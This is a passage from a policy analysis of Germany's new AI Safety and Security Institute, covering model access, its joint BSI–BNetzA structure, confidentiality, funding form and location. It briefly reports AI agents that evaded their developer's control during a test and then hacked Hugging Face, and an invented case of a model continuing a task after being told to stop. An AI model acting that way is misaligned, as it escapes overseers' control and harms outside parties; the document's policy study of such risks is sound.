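The Decoder argues that Europe lacked a body that could deal with Anthropic on the same technical level. UK AISI, by contrast, had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch. Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice, so it was not refusing to cooperate with Europe in general. Daniel Privitera, the founder of KIRA, told Politico that Europe had no plan for securing access to such models, and the events of the following months confirmed his assessment.

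A public body with the right remit and enough staff was evidently not enough to secure prompt access to Mythos. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 employees and its own safety unit, yet the Commission could not get access for weeks. The office had struggled to hire under rigid pay rules, and key positions were still unfilled the previous autumn. If Germany had founded an institute after the Seoul summit and run it in the same way, Anthropic would probably have treated it much like the AI Office.

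There is also a lot of evidence that access follows American policy. The US government opposed a wider release in the spring, excluded foreigners in June and chose the organisations that got Mythos 5 back first. UK AISI temporarily lost early access in September despite its reputation. ENISA had no comparable record but got Mythos after months of negotiation by the Commission. Germany might therefore gain as much from pressing its case through the EU, which Theurer proposed, as from having its own institute.

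These objections are strongest for the months after April. Anthropic still seems to have had considerable freedom when it chose its first testers, and a German institute with two years of good work behind it would have had a fair chance of being chosen. DE-AISI started too late for that. Since June, Germany has had to satisfy the US government as well as the developer to get access to an unreleased American model, and technical skill helps mainly in persuading the developer.

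Germany's loss in April was limited, because UK AISI published its main results within a week. The British did not assess German systems, such as the old programs in German banks, but a German team with the right skills could have begun assessing them with Fable 5, which was on general sale for three days before the US order and again from July.

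## What is the institute founded in 2026, and what can it do?

The German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) evaluates advanced AI models and advises the federal government on them. In its first phase, it is a Berlin-based joint project of two existing agencies, BSI and BNetzA. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model or make a developer change one. The government wants to enlarge the institute in a second phase, but announced the institute without settling its legal form, its permanent site or the limits of its remit. BNetzA's role has also created a problem, because the agency supervises AI products while helping to run an institute that developers are supposed to trust with confidential information.

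### From the June decision to the August announcement

The National Security Council made its decision on 8 June. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute would assess the risks of AI and review laws for emergencies, and that the government also wanted more exchange with other countries. Reviewing laws was not among the three jobs that Britain gave its institute in 2023. Such a review could be useful, for instance to find out whether any German authority may disconnect an AI agent that is attacking other people's computers.

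The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's purpose more narrowly, as assessing how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany. Pralle and colleagues also read the council's decision as mainly about cybersecurity. The timing fits this reading, since the decision came two months after Anthropic presented Claude Mythos.

On 9 June, Susanne Dehmel of the industry association Bitkom (2026) said that Germany was drawing level with countries such as Britain, the United States and France. This overstated Germany's progress, since the country had only decided to found an institute, while UK AISI already had more than 100 technical staff.

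The government set up the institute in stages. In July it told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure. In early August, a spokesperson for the digital ministry said that the core of the institute was already working and would grow gradually. The official announcement followed on 31 August, and dpa-AFX noted that it came without a photo call or much ceremony.

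famesystems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) summarises the announcement. It lists these tasks:

- evaluating capable AI models technically,
- analysing how AI affects safety and security,
- advising the federal government on AI strategy,
- building up German expertise in AI safety and the ability to cooperate with others.

The government hopes this work will help it recognise risks early, base its policies on evidence and make Germany less dependent on others in digital technology. According to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), DE-AISI is meant to be a "think and do tank". The phrase suggests that the institute will do practical testing as well as give advice, but will not enforce rules. BSI has said the institute will not regulate companies or supervise the market.

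### Two agencies form a "virtual" institute

The government calls the first phase "virtual" because the institute draws on what BSI and BNetzA already have. It isn't yet a separate organisation, so its staff presumably remain employees of the two agencies. The digital and interior ministries share responsibility for the institute.

This was a quick way to start, because BSI already employed people who understand attacks on AI systems. A new authority or company would have needed a budget, a director and contracts before it could test a model.

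The division of subjects is less convincing, because a single incident can involve both security, which BSI covers, and safety, which BNetzA covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents evaded their developer's control by getting past the limits of a test, which would be a matter for BNetzA. They then hacked Hugging Face, which would be a matter for BSI. If the two agencies disagreed about how serious such a case was, two ministries might have to settle it.

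The agencies' experience is also uneven. BSI had published on language models for three years but had not treated loss of control as a separate risk. BNetzA had received its powers under the AI Act only a month before the announcement, and most of its earlier work concerned telecommunications, energy and other networks. Neither agency specialises in pathogens or chemical weapons, so the institute will need outside help to test whether a model could assist someone in making them.

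France also started with existing organisations. Wählisch lists four bodies that make up the French institute, INESIA, and BSI and BNetzA roughly correspond to the ones for cybersecurity and regulation. BSI can also do some technical testing, but the German core has no counterpart to the French research organisation, even though DFKI and CISPA had been asking for a part in such an institute. Adding one or both would bring the German arrangement closer to the French one without requiring a new law on the institute's legal form.

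The French example also shows that a body of this kind can produce something useful fairly soon. In July 2026, about 17 months after the French government announced INESIA, the institute contributed a paper on testing with limited resources to the international network's work. But the example does not show that a joint project of several bodies can get early access to the most capable models, which was Germany's main difficulty in the dispute over Mythos.

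### What the government now says about loss of control

When it announced the institute, the digital ministry pointed to recent publications on AI safety incidents and to increasingly concrete risks from loss of control. It said that very capable models could endanger the digital environment and the resilience of the economy, society and democracy. The institute's motto is "KI muss kontrollierbar bleiben" ("AI must remain controllable"), according to heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026). Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt made the same point but insisted that Germany also had to keep up with the technology.

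The government sounded very different in July 2025. Asked about models that resist human control, it explained the AI Act and the work of the AI Office but did not say whether the reported behaviour worried it. As late as March 2026, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger presented the KI-MIG to the Bundestag without mentioning loss of control. The same coalition was in office throughout, so a change of government cannot explain the new tone. The ministry's reference to recent incidents suggests that events in the summer of 2026 were a major reason for the change.

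Wildberger went further in September, when he responded to the incidents with AI agents by calling for international oversight modelled on nuclear supervision, according to the news report *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (3 September 2026). "Die Risiken sind real" ("The risks are real"), he said. None of the summit declarations that Germany had signed provided for such oversight.

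Nuclear oversight is an imperfect guide for AI, because inspectors can count fuel rods and seal a store of uranium, but an AI model is a set of files that someone can copy in minutes. Inspectors might find it easier to monitor the large data centres that developers need for training. Any such system would also need the United States and China to take part, as the digital ministry acknowledged that month.

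On 29 September, Wildberger called on AI companies to do more for safety, according to *Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026). A week later, n-tv's *Bundesregierung warnt, aber der Weltuntergang fällt derzeit aus* (2026) described the government as spreading constructive optimism together with TÜV, the German technical inspection organisation, while still warning of risks. The head of TÜV wanted the EU to become sovereign in AI. The government had become more worried about loss of control than it was in 2025, but it was still concerned about competitiveness.

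### The first months of work

The two agencies are examining leading models, mainly for cyber risks and loss of control, according to invest-in.berlin. Its account names no models and gives no results. The August announcement did not give the institute's number of posts or budget, and the two ministries had not answered a question about this by 1 September, as famesystems reports. The posts that the KI-MIG created at BSI and BNetzA don't indicate the institute's size, because they are for supervising AI products.

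By the time of the announcement, the institute's contacts abroad already included technical exchanges with France, Britain and the AI Office. The ministry wants cooperation with European and transatlantic partners to be a particular priority.

The AI Office could be an especially useful partner because it can require information from developers that DE-AISI can only request. Britain has more experience of testing unreleased models. Neither partner can pass on everything it learns, because developers may have shared some of it in confidence.

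Representatives of the German agencies were due to discuss the institute publicly on 23 September. The conference programme, AI & Data Summit and Quantum Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026), lists Daniela Brönstrup, vice-president of BNetzA; Luise Kranich, a department head at BSI; and Konstantin Sietzy, a deputy director at UK AISI. It lists both German speakers under their agencies' names, as one would expect of a virtual institute. The panel was scheduled during the weeks when UK AISI lacked early access to new American models.

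### Which risks and which models?

The government has settled more about the first phase than about what comes after it:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| **Subjects** | Security and safety of advanced models | Broader, with limits still open |
| **Structure** | Virtual core of BSI and BNetzA | Open |
| **Site** | Berlin | Open |
| **Regulatory powers** | None | None planned |

Thomas Jarzombek, a parliamentary state secretary, has said that the institute will cover more subjects and have more capacity, and the digital ministry has confirmed this. Pralle and colleagues find two further signs of a broad remit in the announcement. The institute is to assess the opportunities of advanced models as well as their risks, and to share security-relevant findings with companies and civil society as well as the government.

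The Seoul Statement of Intent describes the role of such institutes more narrowly, as safety research, testing and guidance. Studying opportunities as well is partly harmless, because the same test can reveal both opportunities and risks. For example, a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software could help the hospital fix them or help a criminal exploit them. But if ministers also expect the institute to help German companies adopt AI, its staff may hesitate to publish results that make a popular product look unsafe. Wählisch warns that the institute could become an extension of industrial policy.

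Sharing findings with companies helps banks and power plants, which have to repair their own systems. It also makes confidentiality harder to maintain, since some of the companies receiving them may compete with the developer whose model the institute has tested. The institute could tell a power company which kinds of attack to prepare for without revealing which unreleased model had carried them out.

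Which models the institute will cover is also undecided. The simplest option would be to adopt the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which would give Germany a legal definition and a list of developers to approach. Pralle and colleagues consider this too narrow because it would leave out specialised models, such as those for genomes. They want a definition that does not depend on today's model designs and extends beyond proprietary models.

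Including open models would suit a young institute, because DE-AISI could download and study them without asking a developer for permission. The results would also matter in practice, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it.

A definition based on danger requires somebody to judge the danger first, and the institute cannot thoroughly test every new model to do so. It could begin with short tests and thoroughly test only the models that do unusually well, much as INESIA recommends for evaluators with few resources. This approach would still miss some dangerous models, but a small team that tried to cover everything would probably miss more.

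### Why developers might hold back

The two agencies in the core have powers that the institute itself lacks. Pralle and colleagues think that this could discourage developers from sharing information. With an invented case, the problem looks like this:

1. An American developer lets DE-AISI test a model before its release. It also hands over its own test results, which show that the model sometimes continues a task after an instruction to stop. No law obliges it to give these to a German institute.
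2. Because BNetzA is part of the core, its staff learn of the results.
3. After the release, a German company builds the model into a product that BNetzA supervises.
4. BNetzA suspects that the product is unsafe because of the model, and asks the European Commission to use its powers over the developer.
5. The Commission demands documents and orders the developer to reduce the risk.
6. The next time, the developer shares less with DE-AISI, or nothing at all.

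A cautious company would go straight to the last step. The problem can arise even if BNetzA never makes such a request, because the developer's lawyers only have to consider it possible. BSI's enforcement powers in information security raise a similar concern.

The risk to developers is smaller than it may look, because they already have to report serious incidents involving their most capable models to the AI Office, and BNetzA can turn to the Commission only in connection with its own tasks. But the AI Office's authority over unreleased models is less certain, and DE-AISI most needs voluntary access to these models.

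UK AISI, which has no regulatory powers, tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April, while the AI Office, a regulator, still had no access weeks later. This is consistent with the concern but does not prove that regulatory powers deterred Anthropic, since American policy and UK AISI's greater experience may explain the difference just as well.

Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share with BSI and BNetzA only general findings that do not concern a particular developer. For example, it could report that the newest models can now find flaws in old hospital software, without naming the model or sharing the test results the developer had supplied. BSI could still warn hospitals.

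This remedy fits a separate institute better than the present one. As long as BSI and BNetzA form the core, the people who receive the confidential information work for the agencies that are not supposed to have it. Until the institute becomes independent, the agencies would need an internal barrier, with staff who do no supervisory work, files that their colleagues cannot open, and a written agreement with the developer on how they may use its information. BSI's statement that DE-AISI is not a regulator helps, but a developer will also want to know who can read its documents.

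### What a state-owned company could do

Wildberger wants the institute to have "top expertise from world-class experts". Normal public-sector pay makes that difficult, so Pralle and colleagues, like KIRA and Bitkom before them, favour a limited company owned by the federal government. Lawyers call this formal privatisation, meaning that the state keeps the task and the ownership and changes only the organisational form.

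The model is SPRIND, the federal innovation agency. As a company, it is not bound by public-sector collective agreements in the same way as an authority. The federal limit on pay, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, would still apply, but section 5 of the SPRIND Act of 2023 lets the company decide on exceptions itself. Parliament reasoned that employers in highly competitive fields have to negotiate quickly and be able to make binding offers.

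If DE-AISI wanted to hire a researcher who also had an offer from an AI developer, a rule like SPRIND's would let the institute's director agree to a higher salary during the negotiations. Otherwise the institute would have to seek an exception, and the researcher could accept the other job in the meantime.

The second advantage is more freedom over when to spend money. Public bodies usually get money for one year at a time, while developers release models when the models are ready. If a company postponed a release from November to February, an institute could have money for testing in the wrong year. Section 15(2) of the Federal Budget Code allows an arrangement called *Selbstbewirtschaftung*, or self-administration, under which a body can carry money into later years and move it between approved purposes. SPRIND's right to carry over 30 percent of its annual funding is based on this arrangement.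 Research institutions outside the universities can use it too, so it would not be unusual for DE-AISI to have it.

Both advantages depend on legislation. The Bundestag would have to exempt the institute from the pay rule, and its funding rules would have to set the share it may carry over. The company's articles of association could then define its tasks and its relations with other public bodies. Limited liability would, in principle, also cap the financial risk to the federal budget.

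It is unclear whether a public authority could get similar freedoms. UK AISI is part of the British government yet pays more than the rest of the civil service, so a state can make such an exception without founding a company. German budget and employment law may make this harder. The advantage of a company for Germany is that parliament could copy the tested legal text for SPRIND instead of inventing a new arrangement.

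The government's rights as sole shareholder would keep the institute accountable, but ministers could also use them to influence which risks it studies.

### The contest between cities

The government chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the government's work. The digital ministry, the interior ministry and the Chancellery took part in the decision. The site for the second phase remained undecided, so the cities that had lost could keep campaigning.

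Saarland made the most determined bid. Its capital, Saarbrücken, has DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck institutes, branch offices of BSI and BNetzA, and a university with a strong computer science faculty. The state's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, possibly including the institute's rent for a time. The opposition CDU also supported the bid, and its leader in the state parliament, Stephan Toscani, called Saarland "the ideal location". After the decision for Berlin, the state's economy minister said he would have preferred a single decision on the whole institute, based strictly on the merits. He said Saarland would try again in the second phase.

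Bavaria campaigned for Munich, which has many technology companies and research institutions. Individual members of the Bundestag proposed Dresden and Darmstadt, a city known for engineering and cybersecurity. In Bonn, the institute would have been next to BSI's headquarters.

Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin for the second phase as well. An institute that advises the government may have to explain a new risk at short notice and discuss classified material, which is easier when the ministries are nearby. The government used a similar argument when it moved the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service, the BND, from Pullach in Bavaria to Berlin. Berlin also has a large AI industry and a branch of DFKI, and may appeal to more applicants.

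Germany traditionally spreads its federal institutions across the country, and Saarland sees the institute as part of its transition to a technology-based economy. These are legitimate aims of regional policy, but they have little to do with how well the institute can advise the government. Saarbrücken's researchers are a better argument for basing the institute there, but it could work with them from Berlin, and frequent confidential meetings with ministries would be harder to arrange from Saarbrücken.

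### Who acts on a dangerous finding?

Wählisch thinks the choice of city matters much less than what happens after the institute discovers a serious risk. He wants the government to specify in advance who must act on it, including when BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office must step in. Otherwise, he argues, DE-AISI could produce technically impressive research that changes nothing.

His proposal conflicts with Pralle and colleagues' remedy for the confidentiality problem. They want to keep information about individual developers from the German supervisory authorities, but an authority can hardly act on a dangerous model without knowing which one it is.

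A rule agreed in advance could reduce the conflict. In IT security, people who find a flaw commonly tell the manufacturer first and give it time to fix the flaw before publishing. DE-AISI could similarly inform the developer first and turn to the AI Office only if a serious danger remained after a fixed period. Developers could then predict the institute's behaviour before granting access, though some would still refuse, and an immediate danger would require an exception.

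Wählisch also sees an imbalance between an institute and the companies whose models it tests. The institute needs their cooperation, so if it criticizes one model harshly, it could lose access to the next. A company can mention government testing in its own report on a model without revealing what the testers found or how the company responded. Readers may take the mention as a sign of approval. DE-AISI could guard against this by agreeing to test a model only if it can publish a short summary of its own.

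He adds that DE-AISI must monitor its own experiments closely and restrict what the models can access, because UK AISI's tests have shown that an evaluation can cause harm outside the laboratory.

Wählisch also wants a clear division of work with other bodies, to avoid competing assessments and confusion over who must respond. One job he suggests is advising German authorities on how to challenge assessments by AI companies or foreign institutes. This would suit the first phase well because it requires people who can judge whether a test was sound, but often no access to the unreleased model. For example, if a developer reported that its model had failed to break into a simulated network, DE-AISI could ask how many attempts the testers had made, whether they had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and which tools it had.

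He would judge the institute by its effects rather than the number of its reports. It should record whether a test led a company to change a model, helped an authority prevent an incident or improved the defences of critical infrastructure, and whether others adopted its testing tools. Much of this will have to stay confidential, so he suggests publishing aggregated figures and anonymised cases. Even these will be hard to interpret, because a developer that changes a model after a test may have planned to do so anyway.
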